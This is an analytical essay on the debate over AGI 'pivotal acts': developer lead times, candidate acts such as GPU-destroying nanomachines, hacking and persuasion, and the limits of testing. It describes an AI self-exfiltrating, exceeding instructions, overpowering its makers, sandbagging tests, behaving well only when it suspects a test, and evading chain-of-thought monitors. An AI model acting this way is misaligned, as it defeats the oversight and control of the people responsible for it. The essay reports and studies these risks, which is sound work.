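Even if a pivotal act is necessary, it doesn't follow that a particular company should plan one. The company would have to be first, which it might not know until late. Every company that accepts the argument therefore has a reason to try to be first, especially if it considers its rivals careless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this "benevolent preemption" and argues that it raises total risk by accelerating the race. The company's AI would also have to actually be aligned. In the version of the argument Critch heard, the developers act once they believe they can safely give their AI instructions,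 and they might be wrong.

One participant in the debate suggested that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act may well be a bad idea, but that good people who find themselves able to carry one out should perhaps do it, since by then they would have learned that AI had advanced very fast, that others were probably close behind, and that regulation had not prevented any of this. Another participant replied that AGI developers should take the option seriously earlier and make it more central to their strategy.

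The middle position has a practical problem. MIRI's 2017 account called for an AI with no more capability than its tasks require, and a developer cannot build such a system without first choosing the tasks. A company that had refused to think about pivotal acts would have to improvise one with whatever general system it had built for its customers. People who believe an act is necessary therefore have a reason to want someone to plan it, even if they dislike the idea of a company doing so.

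Christiano argues that no single act has to be pivotal. He thinks aligned AI can greatly reduce the risk through many contributions, and that searching for one decisive act gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI labs should do. He also objects that a lab powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see such a lab as a threat to their existence.

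Herd predicts a pivotal act rather than recommending one. In a later edit to his essay, he wrote that the dangers of letting AGI spread now seemed so obvious to him that the first groups to control it would probably attempt a pivotal act. He expected them to act before the spread of AGI fully capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors with little or no human help. If he is right, even people who think no company should plan a pivotal act have a reason to work out which acts would be least dangerous.

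## How long a leading developer stays ahead

Herd's prediction assumes that the first groups to control AGI will have time to act before it spreads. That time depends on their lead, the months between the first developer reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. Yudkowsky's argument requires the pivotal act to happen while only one or a few actors have AGI, because each new actor is another project to stop and might be careless. But the leader also needs those months for safety work, so the more carefully it checks whether it can trust its system, the less time it has to act before rivals catch up.

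In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky forecast in June 2022 that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. He did not explain how he arrived at either number. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the gap at six months for Facebook's laboratory and a year for an open-source group. His argument doesn't depend on which figure is right, as long as others catch up before anyone can make a powerful system safe. He thinks this deadline would threaten humanity even if developers could safely retry as often as they liked, which he says they can't.

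Researchers can measure how far apart AI developers have been so far, but not how far apart they will be when one of them builds the first superhuman AI.

### Leads since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many test results into a single score for each model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median top-scoring model has kept it for about seven weeks.

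Seven weeks probably understates how far ahead a leading company is. The figure measures how long individual models stay on top, so a company that beats its own best model ends that model's time there without losing its lead. The index also treats a rival that edges ahead by a point the same as one that leaps ahead, and the jumps between leaders have become smaller. GPT-4 shows that a large enough leap can still give a company a year's lead, though far fewer companies were competing at that level then.

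The gap between the leading models and those anyone can download matters more for the number of actors. Developers of these open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and cannot recall them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 entry in its *Open-weight models* collection put the lag at about three months. An August 2025 entry in the same collection found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best AI from a year or less before.

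The lag is longer for hacking, one of the skills a pivotal act by sabotage would need. Epoch estimates it at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

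By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States.

The real gaps may be wider than these. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that the outside companies hosting open models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead suggested by release dates, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing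 them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave similar figures in November. According to WSOC-TV, he said the American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. He sees his own company's unreleased models and has better information about competitors than most people. But he was explaining why Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks was a substantial sacrifice, and shorter leads make the sacrifice look bigger. His numbers still agree with those Epoch compiled for other purposes.

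Taken at face value, the measurements suggest that the leader would have less than Yudkowsky's two years. A second American company would catch up within months and a Chinese one within a year. Somebody would publish a comparable model at around the same time, and there would then be too many actors to count. This extrapolation is weak because it assumes that the ability to destroy the world would spread between developers as test performance does. The leader might have longer if the last steps toward that ability require far more computing power than open-weight developers can get, or much less time if they require one clever idea, because ideas leak.

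### Four months of lead and twelve months of checking

Suppose a developer finishes a system that could shut down every other AI project, its nearest rival is four months behind, and the developer's safety team wants twelve months to check the system. Checking takes a long time partly because no rehearsal is much like actually shutting down the other projects. The rival finishes a similarly powerful system in month four, so it has had that system for eight months when the checks end. By then, other companies have probably built similar systems too.

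With a four-month lead and twelve months of checking to do, the developer has three options. It can act before its lead runs out, with at most a third of the checking done. Running the most informative tests first would teach it more than a third of what it hoped to learn, but it would still be using a system that its own safety team had not cleared. It can finish the checks and give up the plan, relying instead on its rivals to be careful or on defences against them. Or it can try to extend its lead to more than twelve months, because it needs time for the act as well as the checking.

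The rival's arrival in month four does not have to be a disaster, because both companies get more time if the rival also spends a year on checks. The gap that matters most to the leader is therefore the one to the first competitor that would use such a system carelessly. That gap is harder to estimate than the gap to the next competitor, and even the gap to the next competitor is uncertain, because the leader's rivals have unreleased models too.

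The leader controls some of its lead. Companies close behind save effort by copying, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the shelter of the rider in front. They can train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. They can also buy specialised training data for a fraction of what the leader paid months earlier, pick up research ideas, or steal secrets. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk relies on, calculates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

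A leader that released nothing would deprive its followers of much of what they learn from. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between them might hardly change. Hiding only part of a model's output may not be enough. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that concealing its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around these measures. Customers who use a model for programming can still see the code it writes and most of the actions it takes, and programming is a large part of AI research.

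In the example, complete secrecy might stretch the lead over Chinese companies to 13 or 14 months, only slightly longer than the checking takes. It would add much less to the lead over another American company with similar computing power and its own model. The developer would also give up the income from selling its best model, which pays for much of the computing power that put it ahead. Even then, a rival could end the lead in a day by stealing the weights.

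### Whether AI-run research would widen the lead

A small lead might grow if the leader's AI designs better AI. The leader could then improve faster each month, and a rival four months behind might never catch up. The most detailed evidence on whether this has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

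METR had scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its systems, figures for computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. As quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, METR found that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributed most of the present acceleration to AI, mainly to people using it as an assistant, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months.

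Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data. The scores of released models are weaker evidence on their own, since the commentary concedes that someone looking only at them could argue for one jump in early 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

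Staff who use Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it makes them about 12 times as productive, which seems hard to reconcile with the company moving only twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers an explanation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows as before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, output rises with the square root of each, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast with the same experimental computing power takes four to nine times as much work. Later discoveries are harder, which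 raises the figure to perhaps ten.

The polls are unreliable, and Cotra calls her own estimate very uncertain. But her reasoning shows why faster progress doesn't automatically compound. AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because human staff can't grow that fast. She thinks AI's contribution may grow quickly enough for a naive extrapolation to reach superintelligence within a year.

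Even if she is right, the leader's head start in months might not grow. If each company's speed depends only on how good its own AI is, a follower four months behind will reach each stage four months after the leader, however fast both are moving. The gap in capability at any given moment does grow, because four months at double speed produces as much progress as eight months at the old speed. This would help a leader that wants to overpower its rivals or defend against them, but not one that wants to stop and check, because the follower would still catch up in four months.

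Other factors could change the result in either direction. A leader with more computing power can run more AI researchers than the follower could at the same stage, and would pull away. The follower can move faster by skipping experiments that the leader has already done. If the leader sells its research AI to everyone, its rivals also speed up, and a gap that would have taken four months to close might take two. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, so he evidently thinks competitors could copy at least some of what Anthropic does.

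The measured leads do not settle whether the leader's advantage is growing. Epoch's gap between open and closed models barely changed between late 2025 and May 2026, and the UK institute's gap for hacking shrank, even though, according to METR, Anthropic was already speeding up. Both measures compare released models, so they would not show an advantage growing inside a company until it released the models responsible.

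### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949, and the Americans knew that others would try to end it. Bostrom uses the case in *Superintelligence* to ask whether a leader with a decisive advantage would use that advantage. He describes two ways the United States might have kept its monopoly permanently. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have bargained with the bomb to create an international authority strong enough to stop anyone else from building one.

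People proposed both at the time. Some, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured threatening or fighting a preventive war. The American government tried a version of the gentler option in 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled nuclear materials and technology, and no great power could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted in any such body, refused. The United States did not attack, and it lost its nuclear monopoly.

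It is doubtful that an attack would have worked, since the American arsenal held only about a dozen bombs in 1947. The United States also misjudged its lead. In July 1949 a CIA memorandum gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviets tested one the following month. An AI developer planning its checks around a four-month lead would be relying on a similar estimate of how far behind its competitors are, even though they hide their best models.

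The case counts somewhat against Herd's prediction. Bostrom suggests that groups of people hold back from seizing such advantages because they are unsure of winning, disagree among themselves or have moral objections, all of which would also affect the staff of an AI company. A single case cannot support much of a forecast, though, and the alternative to acting was different. The United States could let the Soviet Union have the bomb and deter its use, and both countries survived. People who think an unsafe AGI anywhere would kill everyone do not believe they have that option, so they would feel more pressure to act. They would also have less time to act, because they would have to spend part of their lead checking whether their AI followed instructions, a problem the United States did not have with its bombs during its 49-month nuclear monopoly.

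## Why stopping all other projects seems to need dangerous AI

A lead of a few months would matter much less if the leader could stop all other projects with an AI too weak to hurt anybody, because it could use that AI on the day training finished and skip the year of checks. People in this debate call this a weak pivotal act, and Yudkowsky thinks none exists.

### The argument against weak acts

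In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If those people could win without AI, they could do it today. They can't, so they need a system that can work out things they were nowhere near working out themselves, and he thinks no such system is safe merely because it is weak. He had made the same argument in the September 2021 conversation that MIRI published, saying that if the act didn't take superintelligence, "we could go do that thing right now".

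He calls this the trade-off between safe and useful. When somebody asks why developers don't use AI only for some harmless-sounding job, he usually answers either that the job takes powerful thinking, so it isn't harmless, or that an AI confined to it would leave a careless competitor free to destroy the world six months later. On Arbital, his examples of a perfectly safe "AI" that can't carry out a pivotal act are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. He asks whether there is a pivotal act for which an AI could be made much safer by leaving it unable to do certain other things. He isn't hopeful, because most interesting tasks turn out to need general abilities.

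A system that passed his test would resemble a nuclear reactor, which is safe only while people maintain the features that keep it from melting down. It would be able to kill everybody, but its design, if it worked, would prevent that.

Needing AI to stop all other projects doesn't necessarily mean needing a brilliant AI. People fail to do things for lack of money, time or agreement as well as for lack of ideas, and a fairly ordinary AI can supply some of what is missing. For example, a government that wanted to inspect every data centre on Earth would need a huge number of inspectors but no new ideas.

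States can also already sabotage rival projects. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a state can extort insiders into tampering with a rival's training data or chip factories, have hackers quietly spoil a training run and, as a last resort, attack openly. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and burying one would push the cost into the hundreds of billions. A major military power could therefore wreck many of the world's largest AI projects now without any help from AI. It presumably holds back because it fears retaliation and because few leaders think the danger from AI justifies a war. Yudkowsky's argument works well for a company, but for a state it shows only that the acts available without dangerous AI are terrible.

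He also points out that people have looked for weak acts and not found any. One participant in the debate replied that he wasn't convinced, and that he wouldn't write about a workable idea if he had one, because it would certainly be politically unacceptable. If others feel the same way, the lack of public proposals is poor evidence that no weak acts exist. Some people do still propose ideas in public. For example, LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page lists a September 2024 post on whether creating bacteria that decompose metal would count. Such bacteria would presumably destroy pacemakers as well as graphics cards.

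### Destroying chips with nanomachines

"Burn all GPUs" refers to machines Yudkowsky described in the 2021 conversation, which would copy themselves, operate in the open air and do nothing except melt GPUs. An AI would have to design a machine that can feed itself from its surroundings, recognise a GPU in a server hall in Texas or a teenager's bedroom, leave alone the similar chips in a hospital scanner, and stop copying itself when the job is done. No existing tool comes close to this. An AI that can design such a machine can also design machines that look for people, and Yudkowsky's extinction scenario relies on the same technology.

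He still prefers it to an AI that models human psychology or writes AI code. He guessed that the first workable solution to alignment would be 98% getting the AI not to think about dangerous topics the task doesn't need, and 2% getting it to think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a plan that kills everyone.

The AI could not learn this job by practising it. A program can play millions of games of Go, but nobody can make a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, and people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs. So the AI must do well at something very unlike its training, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can do this would no longer be safe just because it is weak. Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that such projects would work differently. He expects AI systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine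 what they have learned in large collaborations, which would at first include many people. Human engineers build new aircraft in much the same way, without a million practice attempts.

A commenter who had worked on hardware and software raised a more practical objection. In the commenter's experience, thinking of a solution is less than 1% of the effort, and the rest is making it work. New machines need new production lines, and even standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage, and sometimes a year or more during it. Even at the pre-shortage speed, a developer with a four-month lead would have time to order parts only once. The commenter also expected the first two versions to fail, the project to cost billions, and its technicians to talk about it outside work.

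In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI doesn't have to build the factory. It orders proteins by mail, and these are supposed to assemble into a factory themselves. Nobody knows whether that would work. But if the commenter is right that construction is slow, it is slow for a hostile AI too, as the commenter accepted. Anyone who rejects the pivotal act for this reason should also be less afraid of a sudden attack by nanomachines, which is a large part of what the act is meant to prevent.

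### Sabotaging computers

To stop rivals by hacking, an AI would have to break into the networks of every serious project, including government ones, and ruin their data, models or hardware at about the same time. Existing tools can do some of this, but the most famous attempt shows how hard it is to do it completely.

Stuxnet was a program aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. CBS News reported that many computer security experts suspected the United States and Israel of being behind it. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used inspectors' reports to find that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or about 11.5% of the peak of 8,692.

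The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the program must have arrived on a removable drive, perhaps carried in unwittingly by a worker. It looked for a particular Siemens controller connected to enough motor-speed converters made by either a Finnish or an Iranian company. In the version that analysts understood best, it then drove the centrifuges for 15 minutes towards a speed at which their aluminium tubes would fly apart. It waited 27 days, slowed them drastically for 50 minutes, and later repeated the sequence. Throughout, it turned off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

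Albright and his co-authors could not confirm that the plant used those converters or rule out a manufacturing fault. Even if Stuxnet did all the damage, it destroyed only about as many centrifuges as could break in an ordinary year, which was up to a tenth of them. The operators had built the plant to let them replace broken machines quickly, and output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Albright and his co-authors write that Stuxnet failed if its goal was to destroy every centrifuge. In a follow-up analysis reported by Dawn in February 2011, they called the effect significant but said it had not stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium.

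AI companies would be easier targets than Natanz in one way, since their engineers need the internet and Natanz's machines did not, but harder in others. A centrifuge runs so close to its breaking point that the wrong speed can destroy it, but software rarely breaks a GPU beyond repair, and companies keep spares in storage. They also keep copies of their data on machines with no network connection, and they use many different systems that each need a separate method of attack.

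A saboteur has to stop every rival project. Suppose there are ten, and an attack on each independently has a 90% chance of succeeding. The chance of stopping all ten is then about 35%. Raising that to 90% would take a 99% chance of success against each project, and someone would still have to keep the projects from rebuilding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists it as an open question whether repeated sabotage is viable. It seems doubtful, because sabotage depends on weak security and companies tend to improve their security after being attacked. A subtler attack that made rivals' models slightly worse than expected, without anyone realising why, might work for longer, but it would only slow the rivals down.

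An AI able to do all this could also break into banks, power grids and the computers that hold other companies' models. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous abilities includes an AI breaking into enough machines to build something smarter than itself. An AI could sabotage other projects without molecular engineering skills, but any AI that could do so would be very hard to switch off if it turned against its makers.

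### Persuading everybody

Persuasion doesn't require breaking anything. One commenter suggested that AI-written propaganda might stop other projects without provoking governments the way an attack would.

Yudkowsky gave the example of letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He thought this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop Facebook's laboratory or some eager group of open-source developers. Too many people would have to agree. A campaign would have to win over the public in democracies and the leadership in countries where public opinion matters less, then keep them all persuaded while their competitors had a reason to cheat. Another commenter found it hard to imagine American media persuading China to close a state-sponsored programme.

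An AI that could persuade all other projects to stop could reach its own developers first. If it could talk the Chinese leadership out of a national project, it could probably talk an engineer into removing a restriction. Yudkowsky counts any AI as dangerous if it can exchange messages with people and understands them well enough to treat them as manipulable machinery.

Christiano includes convincing demonstrations of the risk among the ways aligned AI could help. An honest demonstration doesn't require the AI to be good at manipulation, but governments would have to act on what they see, and Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way.

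### Uploading fifty researchers

Uploading doesn't attack anyone either. In Yudkowsky's example, fifty researchers run as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month, each would live through about 830 years, and together they would do about 42,000 years of work, compared with roughly four at normal speed. Working with anyone outside would be frustrating, because an hour's wait for an answer would feel like nearly 14 months to an upload. Nobody knows whether a human mind would keep functioning for eight centuries, so the researchers might have to restart from earlier copies of themselves every few years and leave each other detailed notes.

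*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into the brain's activity, the reconstruction of its wiring and the hardware needed to run an emulation. Present methods are far from copying a person. Scientists have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has around 86 billion. Yudkowsky's AI would have to close that gap by inventing a new scanner, which in his version would also rely on nanotechnology. He adds that it must do this without simulating whole human brains as test cases.

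The computers are a problem too. Running fifty people at 10,000 times normal speed takes as much computing as running half a million at normal speed, and whoever owned such machines could run other minds on them. A common objection is that people would build better-than-human AI before they could run copied brains, since computers that can run a copied brain could run a mind at least as capable. One participant suggested having a limited AI design the computers, and thought the neuroscience would be harder.

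The scan itself would also be dangerous. Yudkowsky's list of possible existential catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals how the cortex works, after which somebody quickly builds an unaligned AI on the same principles.

### Watching every large computer

Global monitoring needs the least capable AI. It would involve searching satellite images, chip sales, electricity use and network traffic for signs of large training runs. As long as training requires warehouses full of chips, people could do much of this with existing software, and an AI could help just by doing the work cheaply and continuously. But monitoring only finds projects, so somebody would still need the means to shut down a data centre against its government's wishes. If an AI has to provide those means, it needs the abilities that made the other acts dangerous.

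In a conversation from the same series, published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how long control of computing power might last. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had improved efficiency 44-fold in seven years. Yudkowsky thought the great powers could keep AI locked up for about that long if governments controlled all the training chips and if AI, like nuclear weapons, had an obvious danger point. He doesn't think it has one. He compared AI to a bomb that produces more and more gold until, at some unlabelled setting, it ignites the atmosphere.

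If software kept improving at that rate, a system that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 2,300 after seven years and about 50 after fourteen. Inspectors can find an installation of 100,000 chips from orbit, but 50 chips would fit in a garage. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if people could get AGI running on a 1995 home computer, given a hundred or a thousand years. Monitors would have to inspect more and more private places, and a government able to do that could also watch its political opponents. Monitoring might work as a weak pivotal act, but only for some years.

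### An AI that is superhuman at only one thing

Much of the case that pivotal acts are dangerous depends on the assumption that one great ability brings others with it. Otherwise, a developer might build an AI that was excellent at molecular engineering but couldn't hack computers or deceive people. Yudkowsky compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The two skills are nearly the same, so training one also produces the other. The most the developer can do is try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, and then safety depends on whether it obeys.

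Nobody has shown that designing molecules is as closely related to deceiving people as driving a red car is to driving a blue one. Christiano thinks an AI with a human-like mix of talents might become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, in either order. But developers can make research more likely to come first by training the AI mainly on research, giving it research tools and having many copies work on research together. He also weakly believes that AI has a natural advantage at research, because research is so unlike anything people evolved to do. Another participant argued similarly that humans evolved to resist deception but not to check proofs, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would beat people at mathematics long before it could fool them. A sceptic answered that anything able to design working nanotechnology would already be far better than people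 at hacking and could model its operators in detail.

Ngo argued that narrow AI might be able to do serious science. He expected AI to do better research than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence before anyone built AGI. That person has general intelligence, and differs far less from Einstein than either does from a chimpanzee. So if narrow AI could surpass them but never do serious science, its limit would have to fall in the strangely small gap between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit was below even the 10th-percentile person. He thought GPT-3's fluent sentences about economics were no more a sign of scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic.

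Yudkowsky argued that inventing nanotechnology requires throwing away old generalisations, finding new ways to represent a problem and working out which questions to ask. He asked why something capable of that wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans. He and Ngo agreed that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of the work, because it can't invent new concepts. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find cleverer ways of using narrow systems. He suggested that if there weren't enough simulations to learn from, people could train another AI to help with that. Yudkowsky replied that if there are too few examples to train the first AI, there are also too few to train one that makes more examples.

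Ngo also predicted that AI could master mathematics without deep thought, as it had Go. Yudkowsky had a similar view, though he thought mathematics might not be as shallow as Go and pointed out that AI had not yet mastered it. AI has since made great progress in mathematics, and OpenAI has published hundreds of manuscripts from one model. This progress is consistent with both men's expectations, since Yudkowsky had said he would be baffled if nanotechnology turned out to be easier than advanced mathematics.

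The results fit less well with his doubts about science. He had thought it very unlikely that larger versions of GPT-3 would be writing correct scientific papers within a few years. But today's systems are not simply larger versions of GPT-3, and he had allowed that a machine might do science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute. He thought it more likely that any system able to do science would have learned enough shallow tricks to add up to deep thinking, and would no longer be shallow enough to be safe. That might be true, but it is hard to test, because if he is right, every useful result is a sign of danger even if the system never does any harm.

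### Many modest contributions

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversation, thought it rested on two disagreements. One was about whether there is a deep, general ability that quickly takes AI from harmless to frightening. The other was about how easily politics, or harmless AI alone, could end the acute risk period. Christiano is more optimistic than Yudkowsky on both, which is why he doesn't think any single act has to be pivotal.

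He expects AI to be useful for alignment before it is catastrophically dangerous. It would start by suggesting ideas and spotting problems in them, and by the time it could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, but it does mean that alignment work can speed up along with the work of making AI more powerful.

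Some invented numbers show how such gains could add up. If the danger lasts ten years, with a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, humanity has about a 35% chance of avoiding one. If better alignment, security and monitoring halve the yearly risk, that chance rises to about 60%. If the same work also ends the danger after five years instead of ten, it rises to about 77%, without anyone performing a pivotal act as Arbital defines it. This calculation doesn't apply if most of the risk arrives in one week, when a system makes a sudden jump in ability, because measures that needed another three years to take effect would come too late. Yudkowsky strongly expects sharp jumps. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's arguments for them don't make sense and that Yudkowsky misapplies his main analogy, the evolution of primates.

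Christiano also objects to how Yudkowsky compares the options. Restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Yudkowsky's alternative is to build an AI that, by his own account, would almost certainly kill everyone. Christiano gives the political route a much better chance of working than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. A political restriction might last only until better chips and algorithms made it obsolete, but even a few years would matter a lot to anyone who expects alignment research to progress in that time.

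## Why such a system cannot be fully tested before it is used

People can amend a political restriction on computers if it turns out badly. But a developer that plans to use a superhuman system against every other AI project has to decide beforehand whether to trust that system, which depends on whether it is aligned, can do the job, and will stay within its instructions.

Suppose a company tells its system to shut down ten rival data centres and touch nothing else. An unaligned system might use its new access to copy itself out of the company's reach. A loyal but less capable one might disable only eight of the ten. A capable system that shares the company's aim might still exceed its instructions, for instance by wrecking a city's power supply so that nobody can switch a data centre back on. OpenAI also treats control as a separate problem from alignment, and has proposed limits on how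 far AI may surpass people, partly because even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding" might be beyond human control.

The company can test the system's ability by building a copy of a rival's network and watching the system attack it. Ability looks like the easiest thing to test, but a system with its own aims might do badly on purpose to seem less dangerous, so a poor score should not reassure anyone who doubts its alignment.

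### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls a system's first operation at a dangerous level of ability the "first critical try". Developers get no second chance if that try fails, so they have to train and test the system under safe conditions and hope that good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. They can't train it under dangerous conditions, because that would mean letting it try to kill its operators and then penalising it.

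Yudkowsky argues that an AI first faces a real choice about overpowering its developers when it can expect to win, so earlier tests may not reveal that it would try. Similarly, a bookkeeper who would steal only a sum large enough to disappear on will pass every audit of the petty cash. Developers can simulate the AI's choice for a weaker system and train the bad behaviour away, but Yudkowsky expects this fix to fail in a far more capable system.

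He supports this with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for tens of thousands of years human desires mostly served that end. Then technology advanced in a burst, and contraception let people satisfy the same desires without having children. This is a single case, and nobody was supervising it, whereas developers can stop and retrain a model, though only to fix problems they notice.

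Yudkowsky accepts that developers could learn something by deliberately producing expected faults in weaker systems. For this to be enough, he says, they would have to foresee every fault, reproduce each one in the right form and find fixes that still work later. His condition is stricter than necessary, since one fix may deal with several faults, including some that nobody foresaw. But tests do miss faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited use by staff, failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

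Engineers normally make things safe by starting with a limited release and fixing what fails, which works as long as the first failures are small. A pivotal act has no limited release. The company could practise on its own data centre, but nobody there would be trying to keep the system out. Practising on one real rival would be more realistic, but it would alert the others.

### How many clean trials would be enough

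Even if the company could rehearse, showing a low failure rate would take many trials. If a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials only about 5% of the time. So after 300 trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. If one trial fails, the company needs about 470 in total to support the 1% claim. If a realistic rehearsal takes a week and the company can run 20 at once, 300 trials would take 15 weeks, which is most of a four-month lead.

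Yudkowsky's standard, a less than 50% chance of mass death, is much easier to meet. Five trials without a failure would be enough, since a system that fails half the time passes five in a row only about 3% of the time. Designing trials that count as evidence is harder than running enough of them, because the calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in a rehearsal as in real use.

A made-up example shows how much depends on this assumption. Before testing, the company thinks there is an 80% chance that its system is safe, a 10% chance that it is careless and fails one trial in a hundred, and a 10% chance that it will behave perfectly in every test and then turn on its makers in the real act. After 300 clean trials, the chance that the system is careless falls to about 0.5%. The chance that it will turn on its makers rises slightly, to 11%, because such a system was certain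 to pass.

Passing a test can be even less informative because of how companies use tests. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticised a system card, the safety report a company publishes with a model, for describing a process in which developers run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and use the results to guide the training. If developers continue until the model passes, the pass is little evidence that the model is aligned. An unsafe version can also pass by luck. If each unsafe version has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of twenty will pass. A company can avoid much of the problem by keeping some tests out of the training process and using them only once.

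### Models that recognise tests

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied how current models reason about their own situation, including whether they are being tested. They write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests that rely on watching behaviour. This doesn't show that the models were concealing bad aims, since a model might also behave differently because it takes the situation for a puzzle or a game. Either way, the result shows only how the model acts when it suspects a test, and the company needs to know how it acts when it doesn't.

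One remedy is to read the model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the answer, and a separate program can search it for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this works less well on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the change a "substantial decrease".

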